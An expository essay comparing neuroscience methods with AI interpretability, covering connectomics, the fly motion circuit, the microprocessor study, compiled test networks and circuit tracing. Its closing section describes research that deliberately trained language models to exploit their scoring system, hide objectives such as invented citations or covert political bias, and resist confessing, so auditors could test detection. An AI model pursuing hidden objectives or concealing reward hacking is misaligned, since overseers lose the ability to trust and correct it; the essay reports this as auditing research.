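An ablation helps to show that a part matters, but showing what the part does takes more. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state which operation they think the part performs, then predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should not. If Nif specified the song, removing it would cause a lasting loss, but the birds recovered. The recordings showed an immediate drop in HVC's activity and a gradual return, as we would expect if Nif keeps HVC excitable.

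A researcher using this scheme can't know when to stop, because a test only rules out the alternatives that somebody has thought of. The scheme does help show what a label like "backup head" leaves out. Wang and colleagues had good evidence that their three main heads copy names, including weights that raise the score of whichever name a head attends to. They called the other eight backups because of what happened when the main heads were ablated. Rushing and Nanda report that, in more varied text, such heads sometimes copy names without any ablation.

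## Does complete access to the wiring solve the problem?

The researchers who studied the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small could read every weight in the model, but they still had to remove heads to find the backup heads. Neuroscientists have seldom had even the wiring. In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its cells. Neuroscientists now have a large part of such a diagram, and nearly complete diagrams for some much smaller animals, so we can ask how much a wiring diagram explains.

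### Testing Hubel and Wiesel's proposal

Hubel and Wiesel had only inferred that a simple cell receives input from LGN cells whose receptive fields lie in a row. Alonso, Usrey and Reid looked for these connections directly in *Rules of Connectivity between Geniculate Cells and Simple Cells* (2001). They recorded from an LGN cell and a simple cell in a cat at the same time, and checked whether the simple cell tended to fire just after the LGN cell. A direct connection produces a sharp peak in the simple cell's firing 2 to 4 milliseconds after the LGN cell fires.

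Suppose the LGN cell fires 10,000 spikes and the simple cell fires 5,000. If 300 more of the simple cell's spikes than expected by chance come just after an LGN spike, then 3% of the LGN cell's spikes trigger the simple cell, and the LGN cell accounts for 6% of the simple cell's firing.

In all 221 pairs, the receptive fields overlapped, so the LGN cell's axon (its output fibre) probably passed close to the simple cell's dendrites (the branches that receive input). But only 33% of the pairs were connected. In 1995, two of the researchers had found that a connection was likely if the centre of the LGN cell's receptive field lay over a region of the simple cell's field with the same sign (ON over ON or OFF over OFF), and extremely rare otherwise. The larger study found that the timing of the responses and the size of the receptive fields also mattered.

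Other experiments support the proposal. In 1996 David Ferster and colleagues cooled the cortex of cats to silence its cells, and found that the remaining input to simple cells, which came from the LGN, was still tuned to orientation. Two years later, Alonso and Luis Martinez reported connections from simple cells to complex cells, as Hubel and Wiesel had also suggested.

These experiments confirm the outline of the scheme for one layer of V1 in cats. They don't show all of a simple cell's input, because each recording tests one pair of cells at a time, and most of the excitatory input to that layer comes from other cortical cells.

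### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

To see all the connections in a piece of cortex, researchers have to slice it thinly and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such map that also includes recordings of the cells' activity. The project, MICrONS, used a single mouse and covered parts of V1 and three neighbouring visual areas.

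The researchers used calcium imaging to record about 76,000 excitatory cells while the mouse watched film clips and artificial patterns. They then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine around the clock for 12 days so they could stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five microscopes took six months to photograph the slices. Artificial neural networks traced the cells through the images and found 524 million synapses.

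The researchers then had to work out which cell in the microscope images was which cell in the recordings:

1. Experts marked more than 2,900 landmarks, such as cell bodies and branching blood vessels, that they could recognise in both sets of images. A program used these to line up the two sets, with an average error of 3.8 thousandths of a millimetre.
2. Guided by this alignment, experts matched 15,439 cells by hand.
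3. Two programs matched the rest, one using the landmarks and the other using only the blood vessels. Where both programs gave the same answer, they agreed with the experts 89% of the time. This provided matches for 29,620 cells.

The automatic tracing is good for dendrites but often breaks off partway along the thinner axons. People have corrected the axons of only 1,433 of the roughly 84,000 cells that have been separated from their neighbours. An axon needs between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. If each remaining axon took a week, one person would need nearly 1,600 years to finish. The map is also missing some of each cell's partners, because many axons extend beyond the block.

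### Similar cells tend to connect

Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used this map to test whether cells with similar responses are more likely to connect. They started with 148 cells whose axon tracings people had corrected, and found 4,811 recorded cells that received synapses from them. To measure how similar two cells were, they trained a network to predict each cell's responses, ran 250 new film clips through it, and correlated the predictions. Using the recorded responses instead gave the same main results.

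Two cells might connect just because they are close together, so the researchers compared each cell's partners with near misses, whose dendrites came within five thousandths of a millimetre of its axon without forming a synapse. They also compared the partners with cells in the same region that the axon never approached. On average, the partners were most similar to the cell, the near misses less so, and the remaining cells least. This held within V1, within the neighbouring areas, and for connections in either direction between them.

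Ding and colleagues then separated what a cell responds to from where its receptive field lies. Axons tended to run near the dendrites of cells that were similar to their own cell in either respect. But once an axon was close enough to connect, only similarity in what the cells responded to made a synapse more likely. Cells that received synapses from the same cell also resembled one another more than this rule alone would predict.

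The rule is real but weak. The similarity of two connected cells correlated at only 0.032 with the size of their synapse, so it accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in synapse size. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* found the same tendency when comparing the images that most excite each cell, but it used data from the same mouse.

Ding and colleagues also trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. It developed a similar tendency, and removing connections between similar units hurt its accuracy more than removing equally strong connections at random. This suggests that the rule is useful, but nobody can yet work out from it what a particular V1 cell computes.

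### How a fly detects motion

Researchers have got much further with the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. A single light-sensitive cell in the eye responds in the same way whichever direction an object is moving, so the fly has to compare signals from different places and times. In the 1950s Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt watched beetles turn in response to moving patterns and worked out a formula for such a comparison:

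output = *A*(*t* − τ) *B*(*t*) − *A*(*t*) *B*(*t* − τ)

*A* and *B* are the signals from two neighbouring points at time *t*, and τ is a short delay. Suppose a spot of light passes the first point and reaches the second exactly τ later. The delayed signal *A* then arrives together with signal *B*, so the first product is 1, the second is 0, and the output is +1. If the spot moves the other way, the output is −1.

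Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, review how researchers found the cells that do this. The cells are so small that their responses remained unknown for decades. Progress came when researchers bred flies in which they could block, activate or record from one type of cell at a time. The main steps are:

1. Cells just behind the eye split the signal into an ON path for things getting brighter and an OFF path for things getting darker.
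2. Several types of intermediate cell pass the signals on, some quickly and others slowly. None of these cells prefers a direction.
3. Cells called T4, in the ON path, combine fast signals from the middle of their receptive field with slow ones from either side. A slow signal from one side strengthens the response to motion in the preferred direction, and a slow signal from the other side suppresses the response to motion in the opposite direction. T5 cells do the same in the OFF path.
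4. T4 and T5 each come in four subtypes, for motion up, down, forwards and backwards. They excite large cells that add up motion across much of the visual field. Through another type of cell, they also inhibit the large cells that prefer the opposite direction. This carries out the subtraction in the formula.

Blocking T4 cells removes the fly's response to moving bright edges, while blocking T5 cells removes its response to moving dark edges. Blocking both stops the fly from turning to follow a moving pattern.

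In *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for ‘ON’ motion detection*, Takemura, Nern and colleagues (2017) used an electron microscope to trace which cells provide input to T4 and where. They found that the inputs they took to be excitatory reach different parts of the cell from those they took to be inhibitory. But the wiring couldn't show how a cell multiplies two signals.

Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, worked this out by recording the voltage inside T4 cells and the cells that connect to them. Mi9, one type of input cell, is active in the dark and releases glutamate, which opens channels in the T4 cell and lets current leak out. When a bright edge arrives from the preferred direction, Mi9 falls silent and the leak shrinks. This raises the T4 cell's electrical resistance to about 147% of its starting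 value just before the excitatory input arrives. Voltage is current times resistance, so the same input current produces a larger change in voltage.

The researchers then stopped T4 cells from making the receptor that detects the glutamate. When an edge moved in a direction 60 degrees from the preferred one, the response of a normal T4 cell dropped to 73% of its maximum, but without the receptor it dropped only to 90%. Flies that lacked the receptor in both T4 and T5 cells also turned too far in response to bright edges, but not to dark ones.

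*The physiological basis for contrast opponency in motion computation in Drosophila* describes this as perhaps the closest anyone has come to understanding a neural computation completely. There are still gaps. The corresponding input to T5 cells is excitatory, so they must strengthen their signals in some other way. Each T4 or T5 cell also receives input from at least seven or eight cell types, and Borst and colleagues say it is unclear why three wouldn't be enough.

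### A network built from the fly's wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, asked whether the wiring could have revealed much of this without any recordings. They built an artificial network of 45,669 cells, of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections taken from microscope images of fly brains. The voltage *V*ᵢ of each simulated cell follows

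τᵢ d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = −*V*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ max(0, *V*ⱼ) + input from the eye

where τᵢ determines how quickly the cell responds and *r*ᵢ is its resting level. Each weight is

*w*ᵢⱼ = sign × number of synapses × strength of one synapse

The microscope images provided the number of synapses, and data on which genes the cells use provided their signs. Nobody had measured the other values. The researchers assumed that cells of the same type share them, which left 734 numbers to find instead of more than a million. They found these by training the network to estimate motion in film clips.

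They trained 50 such networks from different starting values and examined the ten that did the task best. Together, these ten correctly predicted whether cells respond more to brightening or darkening for all 32 cell types where experiments had settled the answer. They also predicted that T4 and T5 detect motion and that their main input cells don't. Some details were wrong, such as the predicted response of Tm4, an input to T5.

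Both the wiring and the task were necessary:

| Wiring used | Trained on the task? | Brightening or darkening | Direction of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every connection | Yes | Accurate | Accurate |
| Every connection | No | Accurate | Poor |
| Only which types connect | Yes | Poor | Poor |

Even with both, the answer wasn't unique. In some of the 50 networks, the T4 subtype that should prefer upward motion preferred downward motion, and in others it had no preference. The average errors on the task were 5.297 for the correct group, 5.316 for the reversed group and 5.357 for the group with no preference. These differences are small, so choosing between the groups on this basis alone would be risky. But measuring which direction this one cell type prefers would be enough to identify the correct group, which also gets two of that cell type's inputs right.

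The fly's circuit was easier to understand than most of the brain, partly because researchers already had a good idea of what it was for. It also repeats the same arrangement of cells hundreds of times, once for each point in the visual field, so a few hundred numbers can describe the whole circuit. Knowing the cell types helped too. When Lappalainen and colleagues sorted the cells only into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed, the predictions became as poor as those of an untrained network.

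It also helps that each cell connects to only a few others. The researchers tested this on artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. Using only which units were connected, not how strongly, they trained a copy to do the same task. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the activations in the copy had a median correlation of 0.85 with the originals. When 80% existed, the correlation fell to 0.38. If they also had a rough estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 throughout.

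A harder test is to predict the function of cells that nobody has recorded. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the fly's wiring to predict that six other types of cell help it see shapes and signal the orientation of edges. Experiments can test these predictions.

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, researchers still can't use the map to predict the worm's behavior in general.

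The map shows where synapses are, but not how strong they are or, in most cases, whether they excite or inhibit. Cells also release chemicals that drift to cells they share no synapse with. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's cells one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of these chemicals.

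The map was still very useful to researchers with a specific question. In 1985, for example, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to help find the cells that make the worm back away from a touch. They knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, and they could destroy a cell with a laser to see whether the worm still backed away.

### What an artificial network adds

An artificial network has none of the gaps in the worm's wiring diagram. Its weights give the sign and exact strength of every connection, each unit follows a known formula, and no chemicals drift between units. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah lists this complete access to the wiring as one of six advantages over neuroscience, along with being able to record every unit's response to any number of inputs without noise. Researchers can also edit single connections, and thousands of people can study the same network.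 Olah and his colleagues all know one unit in InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a physiologist who finds an interesting cell soon loses access to it.

Another of Olah's advantages resembles the fly's repeated cell types. An image network applies the same weights at every position, so if a filter covers 100 by 100 positions, a researcher who understands one unit understands 10,000. Olah estimates that human V1 has about 150 million cells, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 different units, few enough to study individually.

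He was too optimistic about generating images to excite a unit. He wrote that everything in such an image is there because it made the unit respond more, so the image helps separate causes from correlations. Geirhos and colleagues later showed that a unit can respond to these images for reasons unrelated to how it responds to photographs.

In 2021 Nick Cammarata and colleagues read the weights behind the curve detectors in InceptionV1, rebuilt a large piece of the network from scratch by setting weights by hand, and spliced it into the original. Nobody could do the equivalent with a cat's simple cells. It is a stricter test than comparing responses to a set of images, because the later layers have to work with the replacement's output.

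The curve detectors also form a family, which simplifies the wiring. Suppose ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation, each receive input from ten cruder ones. That makes 100 sets of weights to explain. If the weights depend only on the angle between the two curves, only ten of these sets are distinct, and the other 90 are rotated copies.

Language models apply the same weights to every word, but most of their units don't resemble one another the way cells of the same type do. The units also don't come in types that reappear from one model to the next, as T4 cells do from fly to fly. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights. Only 1–5% of the units consistently responded to the same inputs as a unit in the other copies. Identifying a unit in one copy therefore usually reveals little about the units in another.

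### How hard can the search be?

Researchers who can read every weight may still be unable to find the part of a network that produces a given behaviour. A network with *n* units has 2ⁿ subsets of its units. For 20 units this is about a million, and for 300 it is about 10⁹⁰, far more than anyone could test.

Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2024 that for many questions about how a network works, no efficient method works on every network, given standard assumptions in computer science. The Transmitter reports that the number of interventions needed for a full understanding can grow exponentially with the number of units, and that accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty.

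These results concern the worst case. A trained network may be much easier to understand than the hardest network a mathematician can construct, as the curve detectors were. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some less ambitious questions are easy to answer. For instance, a researcher could list a million units in any order and look for a point where removing all the units above it preserves the behaviour, but removing one more makes it fail. Halving the search range with each test finds such a point in about 20 tests. The remaining units are enough to produce the behaviour, but a much smaller set may also be enough.

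### Are these systems too complex to explain this way?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a broader objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI models, like the weather, are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly. Meteorologists study pressure and temperature rather than tracing every molecule of air, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise study patterns across many units, which they can also use to steer a model.

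They also argue that any short explanation of an advanced model must leave things out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should be possible to make the model far smaller. The explanation will most likely omit the rare cases where simple rules fail, which are often the dangerous ones.

In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in answering multiple-choice questions. These components explained the model's answers less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

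The argument about size gives good reason to doubt that an explanation of a model can be both short and complete, but less reason to doubt that we can explain how a model does one particular thing. The simulated fly circuit has 1.5 million connections, but its method of detecting motion can be described in a few sentences. Much of a language model's size may go towards storing facts, which an explanation of how it works could leave out, just as a library's catalogue can explain how the books are arranged without containing what they say.

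The point about rare cases is harder to answer. In May 2025 Nanda accepted that interpretability probably won't reliably detect a deceptive AI on its own. He still thought it was worth pursuing as one of several imperfect safeguards, since it might catch something the others miss. Interpretability can be useful in this way even if it can't make us certain what a model will do.

### Tracing circuits in language models

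Anthropic's researchers tried to explain individual answers in 2025 with a method called circuit tracing. They first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder, to imitate what parts of the model compute rather than just to rebuild their activations. This gives a replacement model made of features that people can often name. For one particular prompt, they then worked out how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

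contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

A feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature contributes 1.5 to it. Together, these contributions form a wiring diagram for a single answer. The researchers removed the least important connections, grouped similar features, and tested the resulting explanation by changing the features inside the original model.

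Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with a different rhyme. It had apparently chosen the rhyme in advance, which the researchers hadn't expected.

They said the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The diagrams don't explain why attention heads move information from one word rather than another, and even a short prompt can take a person several hours to analyse. In tests on a smaller language model, the replacement model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. Like the simulated fly, the replacement model can reach an answer by a different route from the real system, so interventions in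 the original model are essential evidence.

Another approach is to train a model whose wiring is simple from the start. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the weights were zero, so each unit connected to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark, they found small circuits they could follow connection by connection. This fits the finding that sparse wiring made simulated networks easier to predict. But the sparse models were less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, and the researchers had trouble making them larger while keeping them understandable.

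### Borrowing null models

Researchers who draw a wiring diagram also need to know which of its patterns are meaningful. In 2026, *A Path Already Walked* proposed that interpretability researchers borrow tools from network neuroscience, which has studied brains as graphs of connected parts for two decades. One such tool is the null model, a randomised version of the graph that shows which patterns would appear by chance. The paper lists eight ideas to test, with criteria for failure for each, but it reports no experiments on language models.

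Suppose a circuit diagram contains 30 triangles, each made of three features that all connect to one another. To test whether the triangles are a sign of some special design, a researcher can shuffle the connections many times, keeping the number at each feature the same, and count the triangles after each shuffle. If the shuffled diagrams contain 28 on average, the number of connections at each feature is enough to explain the 30. If they contain 5, something else must account for the triangles.

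The near misses in the MICrONS study served the same purpose. Ding and colleagues found that connected cells in the upper layers of V1 preferred similar orientations, as earlier studies had reported. But the near misses had equally similar preferences, probably because the map happened to cover a part of V1 where many cells prefer the same orientations.

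## Could neuroscience's methods explain a microprocessor?

Besides comparing a result with a null model, researchers can test a method on a system they already understand and see whether it gives the right answer. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience's methods on the chip from an old video-game console.

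They took the idea from Lazebnik's (2002) *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, a joke with a serious point. Lazebnik, who studied how cells die, followed a maths teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem that already has a solution. He asked whether his colleagues' methods could repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts.

He imagined them buying a large supply of working radios, sorting the parts by shape and colour, and removing them one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops without a certain wire. The wire leads to a long metal rod, which the researchers name the Most Important Component. A rival finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, and the two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two matters. (An engineer would probably recognise two aerials and the switch between them.)

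Eventually the biologists have a full list of the radio's parts, their connections and the effects of removing each part. They can replace a part that has visibly burned out, but they can't repair a radio whose adjustable parts are out of tune, because neither the look of a part nor its connections would show the fault. Lazebnik thought biologists lacked a precise, quantitative language like that of circuit diagrams, which lets a repairman spot an amplifier in a radio he has never seen.

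### A chip that people understand completely

Jonas and Kording wanted something more complex than a radio, so they chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The Atari games console used an almost identical version. A project called Visual6502 had already mapped the chip, much as the MICrONS researchers later mapped mouse cortex. Its team dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the wiring partly by hand and by computer. They found 3,510 transistors and inferred another 1,018 simpler ones that they could not see.

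Each transistor in this chip is a switch, in which the voltage at one terminal determines whether current can flow between the other two. Because every transistor follows this known rule, the researchers could simulate the whole chip from its wiring, which nobody can do for the worm's nervous system. They could record all 3,510 transistors without noise and disable any one of them. They treated three games as the chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

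An engineer can explain the chip at several levels. At the top, it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. It keeps the numbers it is working on in small stores called registers, and does arithmetic in a unit that contains adders. An adder for two binary digits produces two outputs:

sum = 1 if exactly one digit is 1

carry = 1 if both digits are 1

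For 1 + 1, the sum is 0 and the carry is 1, which together make 10, the binary for two. The sum output is the same "exclusive or" that the mice needed in the virtual maze. Each output comes from a few logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. This explanation passes all four tests of understanding because someone who knows it can predict what the chip will do, control it, replace an adder with a different circuit that does the same job, and write down the steps.

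### What the methods found

Jonas and Kording first looked for types of transistor in the wiring, as neuroscientists look for types of cell. In the part of the chip containing three of the registers, an algorithm sorted the transistors into sensible groups. One group stored values in time with the chip's clock, two mostly turned 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s, and another controlled the flow of data in and out of the registers. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the groups reflect each transistor's position in the circuit. These differences are real, but they don't explain how the processor adds two numbers.

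They then switched each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| Fatal to one game | 186 |
| Fatal to two games | 200 |
| Fatal to all three games | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them is probably off by one.)

Each of the 186 transistors helps with a general operation, but the games use different operations as they start up. Someone who knew nothing about computers could therefore mistake some of them for Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. If only Pitfall subtracts before it draws its first picture, a transistor needed only for subtraction will look like a Pitfall transistor until someone tests another game that subtracts. The kind of lesion also matters, as it does in artificial networks. Some of the 1,565 transistors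 whose lesions had no effect might have stopped a game if the researchers had switched them permanently off instead.

To measure tuning, they counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some had a single peak like the orientation tuning of a V1 cell. But the researchers knew that none of the five transistors they show is directly involved in setting brightness. The games probably do different work at different stages, and the stages also differ in brightness. If a game runs a counting loop while the screen is black, the transistors that count will seem tuned to black.

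Pairs of transistors were barely correlated, as neuroscientists often find with pairs of cells. Yet a model that treated 64 transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would be active together. Weak correlations add up across many pairs. If 64 equally active transistors all have pairwise correlations of 0.05, the variance in the number active at once is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15 times what it would be if they were independent. Neuroscientists have taken this pattern as a clue to how cells interact, but the simple switches in a microprocessor also produce it.

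The researchers also averaged the activity within regions of the chip, to imitate the local field potential. They found rhythms that differed between regions and looked much like a brain's. Some neuroscientists think such rhythms help brain regions communicate, but in the chip they are by-products of repetitive work.

A method called Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal, *X*, helps to predict another signal, *Y*. Researchers fit

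*Y* now = weighted sum of *Y*'s past + weighted sum of *X*'s past + error

and see how much worse the prediction gets without *X*. On the chip, this gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. The accumulator in the table is the register that holds the results of arithmetic, and the status bits record facts such as whether the last result was zero.

| Influence | What the method found | Does it exist? |
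|---|---|---|
| Decoder on status bits | An influence | Yes |
| Registers on accumulator | An influence | Yes |
| One part of the decoder on another | An influence, in Donkey Kong | No |
| Accumulator on registers | No influence, in Pitfall | Yes |

A shared cause can create a false appearance of influence like the one within the decoder. If the clock drives one part slightly earlier than another, the first part's activity will predict the second's even though the first doesn't affect the second.

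Finally, Jonas and Kording analysed all 3,510 transistors together, using non-negative matrix factorisation. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method describes the activity as a sum of simpler components:

activity of transistor *i* at time *t* ≈ *w*ᵢ₁*h*₁(*t*) + … + *w*ᵢ₆*h*₆(*t*)

Each *h* is a pattern over time that all the transistors share, each *w* is the amount of that pattern in one transistor, and none of these numbers can be negative. The researchers chose six components because six were the easiest to interpret, and compared them with 25 known signals. Two components followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are correct, and the chip can't work without a clock. But someone who found them in an unknown machine would have learned that it runs on a clock, and nothing about what it does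 in each clock cycle.

Most of these results are true of the chip, and many resemble published results about brains. But they would not lead anyone to discover that the chip repeatedly fetches, decodes and carries out instructions, or that it contains adders.

*Testing our tools* (2016), a post on a linguistics blog, points out that if a digital computer produces such brain-like data, the data can't be good evidence that brains are not digital computers. They are equally poor evidence that brains are digital computers.

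### Is a chip a fair test?

One objection is that the games only started up and nobody played them. Jonas and Kording say that the simulator was too slow to play them on and that the controller hardware had not yet been reconstructed.

A more serious problem is that starting a game uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single calculation, but reply that neuroscientists can hardly make an animal use only one part of its brain. They are right, but experiments on animals come much closer to this than the three games did. Newsome and Paré, for example, tested their lesioned monkey on stationary stripes as well as moving dots. The equivalent on the chip would be two programs that are identical except that one of them adds. The transistors that only the adding program needs would probably include much of the adder.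 Jonas and Kording did not write such programs because nobody can write code for an animal.

Neuroscientists also have methods that the study left out. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, an essay for a Stanford neuroscience institute, Benster describes how stimulation could reveal the chip's structure from the bottom up. A researcher who varied the voltages on one transistor would learn that it is a switch. The same approach with a handful of transistors would reveal the logic gates, and then larger circuits such as adders. Benster concedes that this would be harder in a brain, because nobody knows what its modules are or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's. He also notes that brain lesions tend to change behaviour subtly, whereas a game on a damaged chip either starts or crashes. For example, when researchers destroyed cells in a zebrafish brain area thought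 to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often. Such changes reveal more than a crash does, but they can still be hard to interpret.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, objects to the choice of a chip. Engineers design a computer in layers so that each works regardless of what the others are doing. The same transistors can run any game, so there is little reason for one transistor's activity to match anything in a particular game. Brains have no such layers. Development and learning gradually adjust the whole brain, and training does the same to an artificial network. The author suggests that this ties internal activity more closely to the outside world, which would explain why researchers find face cells in brains and nameable features in language models but nothing similar in a chip.

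This is a good reason to expect tuning to be more meaningful in a brain than in a chip, though the author offers it as a guess. It doesn't make the methods reliable, because the chip also had well-tuned transistors, and a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked would have counted them as a success. We can be more confident about MT because researchers also intervened there, and the monkeys' choices shifted as expected from the tuning. Jonas and Kording saw little reason to think their methods would work better on brains, since brains also have rhythms and modules that change their inputs and outputs. But these similarities are loose and don't address the point about layers.

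Neuroscientists also form and test hypotheses, rather than running analyses and hoping that an explanation appears. Jonas and Kording agree that a correct guess would be fairly easy to test, and that someone who knew to look for an adder might find one. They think making the guess is the hard part, because so many models of the brain are possible. Research on the fly's motion circuit supports their view. Hassenstein and Reichardt worked out a formula for motion detection decades before anyone recorded from the cells that carry it out, so later researchers knew what to look for.

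The study shows that unlimited, noise-free data does not produce an explanation on its own, and that an analysis can give results much like those from real brains without revealing how the system works. It doesn't show that neuroscience's methods can't explain a brain, or even a chip, because it used simple versions of them, without a hypothesis or the best available controls.

### Networks with a program inside

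Jonas and Kording mainly recommended testing methods on artificial systems with known answers before trusting them on brains. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circular problem in which researchers need data to tell whether an analysis works, but need a tested analysis to tell whether the data will be useful. Interpretability researchers have all the data they want but, like neuroscientists, usually don't know the right answer, so several groups have built networks for which the answer is known.

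Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented software that turns a short program written by a person into the weights of a transformer. One such program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| Is it x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

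One layer of units computes the second row, and an attention head averages those values to get the third. Each variable has its own directions in the activations, at right angles to those of the others, so there is no superposition. Most of the weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing their activations into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network needed only 6 of its original 14 dimensions. A network that sorted numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its activations no longer matched the original ones well. Compression had changed the mechanism the researchers had built into it. The original network had a separate slot for each position a number could move to, while the compressed version seemed to use a single quantity that grew with the position.

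In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to recover a transformer's program from its weights. It reproduced the program exactly in more than 30% of tests, and in more than 70% it wrote a program that gave the same outputs. They count both as valid, but two programs can give the same outputs by different steps, so the exact-match rate is a safer measure of how often the network found the right algorithm.

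Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement rather than full validation. Researchers still use compiled networks, for example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to make realistic networks whose workings were known by training them to follow a given program. They assigned each step of the program to one part of the network. During training, they replaced a part's activation on one input with its activation on another, and rewarded the network for giving the answer the program would give after the same swap. For example, suppose the program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. If the "Is it x?" values from "aaaa" replace those from "xacx", every fraction should become 0. They also swapped activations in the unassigned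 parts and penalised any change in the answer. Without this penalty, the unassigned parts often affected the answer too.

The collection contains 86 networks, and Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five automatic methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did best, although one gradient-based method was statistically tied with it. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and one of the methods it beat in this test.

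The ranking may not hold for ordinary networks. Gradients in the InterpBench networks were unusually small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap test, and the small gradients may have made some of the methods perform worse. The networks are also tiny, and each does only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them won't work on large language models. That inference is usually reasonable, but not if the method fails because of the unusual way the test networks were trained.

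### Hiding a behaviour for auditors to find

Researchers can also plant a known answer in a full-sized language model for others to find. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective, and three teams identified it.

People can play this game only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They took copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents that described it. They also used two methods, one stronger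 than the other, to train the models not to confess. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The agent had a limited amount of text in which to question each model, then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write a variety of text openings, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less:

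| How the researchers trained the model | Effect of tools that use activations |
|---|---|
| Documents, weaker training against confessing | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations, weaker training against confessing | Success stayed at about 34% |
| Documents, stronger training against confessing | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations, stronger training against confessing | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

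Someone who had tested only the models in the first row would have concluded that these tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of training produces models most like future ones, and recommend testing on models trained in many ways.

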